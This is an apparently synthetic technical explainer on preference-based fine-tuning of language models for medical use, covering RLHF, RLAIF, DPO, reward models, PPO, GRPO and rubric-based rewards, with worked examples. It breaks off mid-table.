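# Fine-tuning language models for expert domains with RLHF, RLAIF and direct preference optimisation

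## Training stages and basic concepts

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by choosing one token after another. Developers first train the model on a huge, varied collection of text. To make it useful in a specialist field such as medicine, law or finance, they often train it further, and some of this training can use judgments about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make these judgments, and the model learns by trial and error to write answers that score well. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI model makes the judgments instead. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the judged answers, without trial and error.

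RLHF, RLAIF and direct preference optimisation all come late in a longer sequence of training. Medicine has the best-documented examples, so the example here is a model meant to answer clinicians' questions. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected such questions on a website where clinicians type in whatever they like and choose between two models' answers. Some questions are short, such as "Is intracranial stenting routinely performed for stroke treatment?" Others describe a patient, such as a healthy fifty-year-old with a first seizure and unremarkable laboratory results, and ask what to do next. Only about a third resembled the factual recall of a medical exam. The rest mostly concerned choices of treatment, diagnosis, explanations for patients and paperwork, which have no answer key, and this is the main reason for training on preferences.

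### From a general model to a specialist

Developers start with a base model, which they train by next-token prediction. The training program goes through a text and adjusts the model to make each actual next token more probable. A base model does little besides continue text. Lambert's textbook on these methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

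Continued pretraining repeats the pretraining procedure, next-token prediction, on a domain corpus, which is a body of text from one field. For the medical model DxDirector-7B, described in *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025), the corpus held 35,000 clinical guideline articles, 16.1 million abstracts and 5 million full papers. Developers can also use hospital records. Those who built EHR-R1 used 3.5 million patient records, according to *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026). Nobody has to label the text, because the tokens the model learns to predict are already in it. The model can learn regularities in the text, such as drug names, the symptoms that occur together and the doses that guidelines recommend. In *Sage-Med* (2026), a selected set of 30 million records with a better balance between types of data gave larger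 medical gains than the full pool.

*Me-LLaMA* (2024) argued that training on example answers cannot make up for medical knowledge that the base model lacks, and that continued pretraining costs far less than building a medical model from scratch. Both points are sound, but the need for continued pretraining depends on how much medical knowledge the general model already has, and many teams apparently think it has enough. Of the representative medical models that Ren and colleagues list, five went through continued pretraining, 29 through supervised fine-tuning and 20 through some form of reinforcement or preference training.

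Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer. Each training example consists of a prompt and an answer to imitate. Training uses the same next-token loss as before, but counts only the answer's tokens. Ren and colleagues describe answers written or checked by medical experts as the gold standard. Experts are expensive, so most teams instead use answers from a stronger "teacher" model, which is called distillation.

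*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) documents one such pipeline from end to end. Its corpus has about 534,000 examples. Some of the questions came from public medical question sets. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote the others, based on those public questions, difficult cases written by clinicians and 14,192 clinical practice guidelines. The same model then wrote the answers. When a question had a labelled correct answer, the team gave the model up to eight attempts to reach it and discarded the question if they all failed.

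Clinicians had a small part in this, but it made a difference. Four of them rewrote the prompts that generated the questions. For example, they narrowed an instruction against "outdated" treatments because it could be counterproductive in places with few resources. One clinician also reviewed 60 items from an earlier version of the corpus and rejected 16.7% of them. The team then changed the pipeline.

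The training raised the general model Apertus-70B's score from 39.4% to 49.3% on HealthBench, a test that grades open-ended health answers against rubrics (lists of weighted criteria) written by physicians. About half of that gain came from longer answers. When adjusted for length, the score rose from 35.7% to 40.3%.

*MedPsy* (2026) is a rare paper that reports results after each training stage, in this case for two small medical models. The first round of SFT brought the largest gains, 7.53 points for one model and 4.83 for the other, and raised HealthBench scores to their final level. The reinforcement learning that followed improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions but left HealthBench scores about the same. With enough examples, SFT may therefore add to the knowledge gained in pretraining as well as teach the model how to answer, though benchmark scores cannot distinguish new medical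 knowledge from better use of existing knowledge. Lambert thinks that light further training, of the kind that specialises a model, mostly draws out ability that the base model already has.

SFT gives the model no examples of bad answers. Each training example shows one acceptable text, and the loss pushes the model towards those exact tokens. A harmless change of wording and a dangerous change of dose both count only as departures from the example. Preference training works on whole answers, including ones to avoid. It can teach the model how much detail to give, what to put first and when to send a patient to a specialist, which are hard to write down as rules. According to Lambert, it mainly affects style and similar hard-to-quantify preferences, with a smaller gain in capability.

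The amount of data used at each stage has changed a lot. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used roughly 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million example answers and about a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable rewards. A program computes these rewards by comparing an answer with a known result or by running a test.

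These training stages do not guarantee a better specialist model. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that medical models, except MedGemma-27B, did not outperform several general ones. The paper cautions that this does not show medical training is useless, because the models also differed in age, scale and overall capability. The choice of starting model can matter more than a later training stage. In *Sage-Med*, two different base models scored 61.26 and 56.95 after the first round of SFT. Two more rounds added 0.76 points to the stronger model and 2.35 to the weaker, so most of the gap remained.

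### Preference pairs

Continued pretraining needs only a corpus, but preference training needs preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label marking which is better. A corpus does not contain these. A guideline on first seizures, for example, gives one recommendation, with no worse alternative marked as such and no pair of replies to a clinician's question in the model's own wording. Someone must therefore write the answers or sample them from a model, and a person, another model or an answer key must then decide between them.

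Suppose the model answers the seizure question twice. Answer A recommends brain imaging and an EEG, explains what each might reveal, and adds what to tell the patient about driving. Answer B only recommends the same two tests. A clinician picks A. Both answers may be correct, and the label means only that A is the better of the two. Lambert points out that both answers in a pair can also be wrong, and a model can still learn from the comparison. He adds that comparisons are used for a practical reason, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

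Teams make the comparison in different ways. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) draws on 26,804 judgments by more than 736 clinicians, who saw two answers without knowing which models had written them. For *MedXIAOHE* (2026), the developers first compared the outputs of several models and brought in people mainly where the models disagreed. Medically trained annotators then checked the facts and ranked the candidates. For *MedLLM* (2026), the developers needed no judge because they took exam questions and paired the correct option with each incorrect one, so a four-option question yields three pairs.

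A preference pair records which of two answers was preferred, but not how good either answer was or why it was chosen. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians also scored answers separately on several dimensions of clinical quality, from −2 to +2, where a negative score marks a clinically meaningful failure. An answer that scored −1 can be preferred to one that scored −2, and the pair won't show that both failed. Wu and colleagues collected 1,571 preferences, 153 of them with an explanation. About a third of the explanations cited depth and detail and about a fifth cited accuracy, but the pairs don't record these differences.

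### From comparisons to rewards

Training needs a number to raise, and a pile of verdicts is not yet a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If we write each strength as p = e^r, where r is a score that can take any value, the formula becomes

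P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The score r is the reward. If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73. The model therefore predicts that A wins 73% of comparisons with B. The prediction depends only on the difference, so rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

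In practice the rewards are not known in advance, so developers estimate them by training a reward model, which is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. For each pair the loss is −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). With the rewards above, the loss is 0.31 if a clinician prefers A and 1.31 if a clinician prefers B, and training adjusts the scores much more in the second case. After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no clinician has seen. Wu and colleagues used the same mathematics to rank their 12 models on one scale.

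Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, single out two of the model's strong assumptions: that preference depends only on the difference between two scores, and that preferences are transitive, so an answer that beats B also tends to beat whatever B beats. Real preferences violate both. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison, and giving each answer a single score cannot represent this cycle. The model also hides differences between judges. A 73% preference for A may mean that every clinician leans mildly towards A, or that 73 in 100 always want the fuller answer and 27 always want the short one. Both cases produce the same pair of scores, so the reward model loses information that matters to a hospital where surgeons and general practitioners want different things from an answer.

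### The objective that the methods share

The policy, written π, is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible answer y a probability π(y|x). The reference model, written π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model, usually from the end of SFT. *MedLLM*, for instance, used each of its SFT models as the reference for the DPO run that started from it.

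RLHF, RLAIF and DPO, in their standard forms, all aim at the same goal. They look for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's answers to prompts from the training set. Optimising this term alone would drive the policy towards the single highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

The KL divergence in the other term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers generated by the policy. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows quickly when the policy favours answers that are very unlikely under the reference model. This protects against errors in the reward model, which was trained on a limited range of answers and may give a high score to strange text. Such text has a tiny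 probability under the reference model, so the penalty on it is heavy.

β controls how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model, π_ref. The best policy under this objective is π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r/β), so the effect of β is easy to compute. Suppose, for simplicity, that A and B are the only possible answers to the seizure question, that their rewards are 2 and 1, and that after SFT the model writes A only 20% of the time.

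| β | Probability of answer A | Expected reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 1.22 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

With a large β, training hardly changes the model, while with a small β the same 1-point gap in reward makes the model give the better-scoring answer almost every time. But r is a proxy reward, an estimate of what clinicians want, and a small β also magnifies its errors. Past some point, a higher score no longer brings better answers, which researchers call over-optimisation. The best value of β depends on the model, the data and how far one trusts the reward.

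### Who judges, and how the model learns

The methods optimise this objective in different ways. Reinforcement learning, with algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, is normally online, meaning that the current policy generates new answers, something scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The original form of DPO is offline. It trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline, so it needs no separate reward model.

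The names RLHF, RLAIF and DPO mix two independent choices, the source of the labels and the training algorithm. RLHF and RLAIF use the same algorithms and differ only in whether humans or an AI model judge the answers. DPO is an algorithm that can use labels from any source. Ren and colleagues list MedFound, a medical model aligned with expert preferences using DPO. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for DPO and related algorithms now consist of answers rated by a strong AI model. The pairs in *MedLLM* came from an answer key, without a human or AI judge. Reinforcement learning can also work without preferences, as in the medical model AlphaMed, where a simple rule checks the answers to multiple-choice questions.

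If a team reports that DPO on AI-labelled pairs did worse than RLHF with clinicians' feedback, the cause may be the algorithm, the source of the labels, or the use of previously collected answers instead of new ones generated during training. A fair test has to change only one of these at a time.

| Method | Who judges | Separate reward model? | Online? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People, such as clinicians | Usually | Yes |
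| RLAIF | An AI model | Often; an AI grader can also score answers directly | Yes |
| DPO | People, an AI model or an answer key | No | Not in the original form; later variants sample new answers |

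## The case for reinforcement learning from expert feedback

Specialists can compare answers that they would never have time to write. In RLHF, a few thousand of these comparisons can train a reward model, which then scores as many new answers as the training needs. In principle, RLHF can also train a better model than SFT can, because the experts only have to recognise better answers when the policy produces them, rather than write them.

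Ouyang and colleagues established the procedure at OpenAI in 2022 with InstructGPT. *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries* illustrates it with a request for three things to do before going to bed. Labellers wrote good answers to such prompts, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labellers then ranked several answers from the fine-tuned model, and the developers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the developers used PPO to train the fine-tuned model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. InstructGPT was a general assistant, but a year later a team at Zhengzhou University applied the whole procedure to Chinese medicine, with clinicians ranking the answers.

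### Training the reward model

In *Zhongjing*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put a general Chinese model with 13 billion parameters through continued pretraining and SFT. They then had it write four answers to each question, with half the questions drawn from its training data and half from outside. When the model writes the answers itself, annotators see the mistakes it actually makes, which are the ones that training has to correct.

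Six annotators, all medical postgraduates or clinical physicians, ranked 20,000 outputs. Their instructions listed nine qualities in order of priority, with accuracy and patient safety at the top and a warm tone at the bottom, so a curt but correct answer should rank above a friendly one with a wrong dose. When two annotators disagreed, a third expert decided. When a question was beyond the model and all four answers were wrong, the team rewrote them to say that the model didn't know.

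A ranking of four answers contains six preference pairs, since the best answer beats three others, the second beats two and the third beats one. Yang and colleagues averaged the usual loss, −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), over the six. Suppose an untrained reward model gives the four answers, from best to worst, rewards of 1.0, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5. The top two are in the wrong order, and that pair has a loss of 0.80. The other five have losses between 0.17 and 0.40, so training corrects the misordered pair most strongly.

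Rankings discard the strength of each preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept some of it. Annotators rated each preference from "slightly better" to "much better", and strong preferences counted for more in the loss. Three to five people judged each pair. The team kept the three judgments that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely.

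The two teams also initialised their reward models differently. Yang and colleagues used their medical model as it was before SFT, because they thought its later conversational training would interfere with scoring. Wang and colleagues started from a chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and their reward model worked well, so the choice is probably not critical.

A trained reward model takes little compute to run. Wang and colleagues estimate that producing one score takes about as much compute as generating a single token, while an AI grader that writes out its reasoning may generate hundreds. This difference matters because reinforcement learning uses so many answers. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports assembling 1.25 million prompts. At one minute per answer, a clinician would need more than 20,000 hours to score one answer to each.

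The reward model's scores are only estimates. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a reward model can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, Wang and colleagues' best conventional reward model was right 73.7% of the time. The policy also changes during training, so its answers come to differ from those the experts compared. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the updated policy's answers and refine the reward model, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, but this means going back to the experts.

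### Generation, scoring and update with PPO

Once the reward model has scored a batch of the policy's new answers, the algorithm makes the tokens of answers that scored better than expected more probable and those of answers that scored worse than expected less probable. If nearly every answer to an easy question scores 0.8, another 0.8 is no reason to change the policy. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) therefore trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the final reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. The advantage, written Â, is roughly the actual reward minus this prediction. If the prediction is 0.5, a reward of 0.8 gives an advantage of +0.3 and the answer's tokens become more probable, while a reward of 0.4 gives −0.1 and they become less probable.

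Generating answers is slow, so PPO makes several updates with each batch. But the advantages describe the policy that wrote the batch, and they become unreliable once the policy has moved far away from it. PPO therefore keeps track of a ratio, ρ, for each token: its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. In the form given by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, PPO maximises the average over tokens of

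min( ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â ),

where the clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it. If the token's advantage is positive, the objective rises with its probability until the probability reaches 0.12, then stays flat. If the advantage is negative, the objective becomes flat once the probability has fallen to 0.08.

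The minimum in the formula lets PPO correct updates that went the wrong way. Suppose a token has an advantage of −1 but its probability has risen to 0.15, perhaps as a side effect of changes to other tokens. Then ρ is 1.5, the unclipped term is −1.5 and the clipped term is −1.2. PPO uses the lower, unclipped term, so the next update can still bring the probability back down.

Clipping alone would not keep the policy close to where it started, because it only compares the policy with the one that generated the latest batch, and many small steps can add up. A KL penalty, which developers usually subtract from the reward, discourages this drift from the starting policy.

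In its full form, PPO needs four models in memory. It trains the policy and the value model, and runs the reward model and the reference model without changing them. If each has 7 billion parameters and each parameter takes two bytes, the parameters alone fill 56 gigabytes. Training takes much more memory, because the optimiser stores a gradient and running averages for every parameter it adjusts. Some teams save memory by making the value model a small extra output layer on the policy. Liu and colleagues add that value estimates can be inaccurate for long answers, which makes training unstable.

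### GRPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without the value model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the baseline. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026), which applies GRPO to clinical questions, gives the advantage of answer i as

Â_i = (r_i − m) / (s + a tiny constant),

where m is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation. The constant prevents division by zero.

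Suppose the policy writes four answers to the question about a first seizure, and they receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5. The squared differences from it are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, so s is √0.05, or about 0.224. The last column of the table gives the advantages under RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), the algorithm Wang and colleagues used. RLOO compares each reward with the average of the other three.

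| Reward | Difference from the mean | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 | −0.40 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 | −0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.34 | 0.40 |

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage and then applies PPO's clipped ratio. It usually adds the KL penalty to the loss rather than the reward.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would produce practically the same advantages as evenly spaced rewards with much larger gaps, even though such small gaps may be noise in the reward model. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, so small gaps produce small advantages. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero under both algorithms and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

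GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same credit. If the best of the four answers contains one wrong dose, training makes that dose more probable along with the rest of the answer. PPO's value model could in principle identify the harmful token if its predictions are accurate enough.

### What expert judgments add

Yang and colleagues compared Zhongjing with and without the RLHF stage. Safety and answer length improved most, while professionalism and fluency improved only a little. Medical experts judged safety, and GPT-4 judged professionalism and fluency. The safety gain fits the ranking instructions, which put safety first. But longer answers also leave more room for warnings, so the gains in safety and length may be connected.

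*HelpSteer3-Preference* applies the full pipeline to a stronger model. More than 6,400 annotators produced 40,476 comparisons. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, and work experience in software engineering to judge code. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the general, science and code comparisons, then used it to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with RLOO. The model's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 80.7 when it was trained with an older reward model.

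The specialists deserve only part of the credit, because more than half of those comparisons were general ones, for which annotators did not need a degree or professional experience. Reward models trained on a single kind of comparison give better evidence about expertise. One trained on only 4,918 science comparisons scored 78.4% on the test RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench, about the same as the 77.1% and 69.7% scored by one trained on 18,638 general comparisons. A specialist's comparison may therefore be as useful for training as several from a generalist, although the two sets also contained different questions.

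The instructions given to experts also matter. The reward model trained only on code comparisons scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding problems, little better than chance. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because they had asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the test measures only correctness.

Wang and colleagues excluded requests for medical, legal and financial advice. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had physicians judge pairs of answers to 7,034 medical questions, with each pair judged three times. The pairs came from public datasets in which people had already chosen between the two answers. A physician's choice matched the original one only 60–64% of the time. Physicians also disagreed among themselves. Judging by the share of unanimous verdicts, two physicians agreed about 70% of the time.

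Lyu and colleagues turned these choices into rubrics instead of training a reward model on them. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric from each majority choice, one physician revised it, and another checked the revision. Overall, 111 physicians took part. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general model. During GRPO, an AI grader marked the policy's new answers against the rubrics, so the method combines RLHF and RLAIF.

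| Test | Before training | With GPT-5.1's draft rubrics | With physician-revised rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| HealthBench, all questions | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| LLMEval-Med, reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 |
| LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 |

The physicians' revisions helped on three of the four measures, but on the hard HealthBench questions they added only 1.7 points to a gain of 16. The draft rubrics did better on safety and ethics, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's view that physicians' supervision made safety-critical behaviour more consistent. However, the middle column still reflects expert input, because GPT-5.1 saw the physicians' choices when it wrote the drafts. Measuring the value of those choices would require another run with rubrics based on the original users' choices.

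The project also shows that expert work can be extended to many more questions. Lyu and colleagues condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles, which physicians helped to refine, and GPT-5.1 used these to write rubrics for 16,872 more questions. On HealthBench Hard, the small model scored 24.4 with principle-based rubrics for the original questions and 27.2 with the additional ones. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 15.0 to 33.4, ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 31.6.

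Imitation did worse in a pilot experiment. The team fine-tuned the same small model on 9,000 answers written by GPT-5.1, which had been given the HealthBench rubrics. Scores on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but scores on 2,000 other questions showed no lasting improvement. This is only weak evidence for reinforcement learning, because the pilot also used different questions and rubrics from the main runs.

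### Combining several rewards

Developers can also build the reward from several parts. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes one reward for helpfulness, based only on the final summary, and another for harmlessness, based on the whole response, including the reasoning.

In medicine, a simple sum could let thoroughness make up for a dangerous mistake. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, tried to rule this out. Their rubrics give each answer a proficiency score S₁ between 0 and 1, a bonus S₂ for qualities such as empathy, and a count S₃ of safety violations. The reward is

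r = clip(S₁ + α · S₂, 0, 1 + b) − λ · S₃,

where α sets the weight of the bonus, b is how far it can lift the score above 1, and λ is at least 1 + b. With b = 0.2 and λ = 1.5, an otherwise perfect answer with one violation receives at most 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3. A safe answer that meets none of the other criteria receives 0, so it still wins.

Geng and colleagues used AI models for most of the labelling. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics, physicians corrected them in batches of 500, and GPT-4.1 marked the answers. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and report gains of 22.3% in overall accuracy and 21.7% in safety compliance on a test that licensed physicians adjudicated.

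Under GRPO, the safety penalty is weaker than the hard constraint they call it, because advantages depend only on differences in reward within a group. If all the answers in a group contain one violation each, the penalty lowers every reward by the same amount and cancels out, so training reinforces the most proficient of the unsafe answers. The penalty can affect training only on prompts where the policy sometimes writes a safer answer.

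### Cost and instability

The usual objection is that experts cost too much. According to *Decoding large language models for radiology*, the amount of feedback needed from radiologists has held back RLHF in that field.

Lyu and colleagues report paying physicians $24 an hour for 632.2 hours of work, a total of $15,172.80. Each question took 5.4 minutes and cost $2.16 on average, including three judgments of each pair and at least two reviews of each rubric. The physicians must have worked fast, and $24 an hour is far below what doctors earn in many countries. Even at ten times the rate, the labels would have cost about $150,000, which a company that sells medical software could afford more easily than a university department.

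Existing records can supply preference pairs at lower cost. *PrivMedChat* (2026) used real physicians' answers as the preferred ones and had Llama-3.1-8B write the rejected ones in the role of a non-expert, which produced roughly 10,000 to 50,000 pairs without manual labelling. The weakness is that nobody compared the answers. A reward model could do well on such pairs just by distinguishing a physician's style from a language model's, which would not help it choose between two answers from the same policy.

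Compute requirements vary more. On four A100 GPUs, Zhongjing's reward model took 5 hours to train and PPO took 46, out of 221 hours for all the stages together. Yang and colleagues kept the compute low with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters frozen. PPO runs in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* typically took about 48 hours each on 32 H800 GPUs, or roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, compared with 184 for Zhongjing's PPO stage. Teams also usually need more than one run to get everything right.

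Instability is harder to solve with more money. Yang and colleagues had to halve the loss when gradients exploded. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, PPO failed with a reward based on medical concepts rather than human feedback. GRPO worked on smaller models but collapsed on Qwen2.5-7B in every configuration, even with a learning rate 20 times lower. Size alone cannot explain the collapse, since Wang and colleagues used RLOO to train a model ten times as large. Some runs can at least be short. In *ClinAlign*, scores typically levelled off within 20 updates, and the team stopped there.

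## The case for replacing expert labels with AI feedback

In RLAIF, an AI model can compare as many answers as the training needs, for a small fraction of a clinician's fee. If a hospital changes its view of what a good answer looks like, the developers can edit the AI model's instructions and relabel the whole dataset, whereas with human labels they would have to hire the physicians again. The AI model's judgments can be worse than those of the best experts, as long as having far more of them makes up for the difference.

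### Turning written principles into labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the approach at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without any human labels of harm, so they wrote 16 short principles for an AI judge to apply. Under one principle, the judge must pick the less harmful answer, the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would give.

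Training began with a model that was helpful but had not been trained to avoid harm. It answered prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The developers then had the same model criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. They did this four times per prompt, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

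The AI labels came next. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model received the conversation, one principle and the answers, marked (A) and (B). The label came from the probabilities that the feedback model gave to the two letters as its next token. Suppose these were 0.42 and 0.28. Rescaled to add up to 1, they give a "soft" label of 60% for A, and the reward model's loss on the pair is

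−0.6 · log σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.4 · log σ(r_B − r_A).

With a 60% label, the loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.6, a reward gap of about 0.41. A hard label of 100% would keep pushing the two rewards apart. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. Letting the feedback model reason in writing first made its judgments more accurate, but also pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. They then limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

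The process produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The team mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied more than 40% of the labels. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels of harm, and it almost never dodged a question. But the comparison was uneven, because the human labels were collected under instructions that had probably led workers to favour evasive answers, while the new evaluators were told to prefer answers that included an explanation. This is also a fair argument for AI labels, since human labels collected earlier still reflect the instructions in use at the time.

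### A direct comparison with human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a more controlled test at Google on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Using existing datasets of human preferences, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large. They used each reward model to train a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, with reinforcement learning.

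To label a pair, PaLM 2 Large first wrote out its reasoning and then gave probabilities for "1" and "2". Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the team showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Human evaluators compared the finished models.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
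| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

The table shows no statistically significant differences between RLAIF and RLHF. In harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

The AI labels did not have to be very accurate to be useful. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label 78.0% of the time, about as often as human annotators agree with one another. For PaLM 2 Extra-Small the figure was only 62.7%, yet evaluators preferred the policy trained on its labels to the SFT model 68% of the time. A reward model can apparently average out many labelling mistakes, but only if they are random. If the labeller always favours longer answers, the reward model will learn to favour them too.

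PaLM 2 is far weaker than current models, and larger labellers agreed with people more often, so the same experiment today would probably favour AI labels more. But it would still provide little evidence about expert work, because a labeller can judge a summary from the post alone but needs outside knowledge to judge a treatment plan. The human labels also came from non-specialists, and ClinAlign found that specialists' choices often differ from those of ordinary users. Lee and colleagues wrote that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

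### Scoring answers during training

An AI grader can also replace the reward model. In the version that Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the policy writes an answer, and the grader receives it with instructions to rate it from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the ten ratings, weighted by the probability that the grader gives to each:

s = Σ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 10.

If the grader gives a 20% probability to a rating of 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. The developers rescale this to between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward. The weighted average distinguishes between two answers whose most likely rating is 7.

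Scoring responses directly with the grader avoids relying on a reward model that falls out of date as the policy changes. With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the grader, evaluators preferred summaries from the directly scored policy over those from a policy trained through a reward model on the same grader's labels 60% of the time. In helpful dialogue, the grader and the starting policy were the same model, and evaluators preferred the trained policy over the starting one 66% of the time. So, at least on everyday tasks, the grader need not be stronger than the model it trains.

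Developers can combine a direct score with simple checks. In *O-Researcher* (2026), the OPPO AI Agent Team trained a model to write long research reports from web searches. An AI grader's score for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability made up 60% of the reward. Another 20% depended on whether the model made a sensible number of searches and page visits, and 20% on correct formatting. Before training, the team had the model answer each question eight times and dropped questions where all the scores were high or all were low, since a model trained with GRPO learns little from them.

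### Marking an answer against a rubric

A single score out of 10 leaves the grader to decide what matters. With a rubric, the developers decide in advance, and the grader only has to check whether an answer meets each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

r(x, y) = Σ w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j,

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if answer y meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between questions with long and short rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version for faults with negative weights, in which an answer earns the size of the weight by avoiding the fault.

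In one question, Gunjal and colleagues ask how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) should receive in the first four hours. His blood values include a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. Suppose the policy answers: "Base deficit × weight × 0.3 = 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours, then repeat the blood gases."

| Criterion | Weight | Result | Points |
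|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit | 4 | Not met | 0 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | Met | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Not met, weight only | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | Not met | 0 |
| Fault: gives the full amount without mentioning the risk | −1 | Avoided | 1 |

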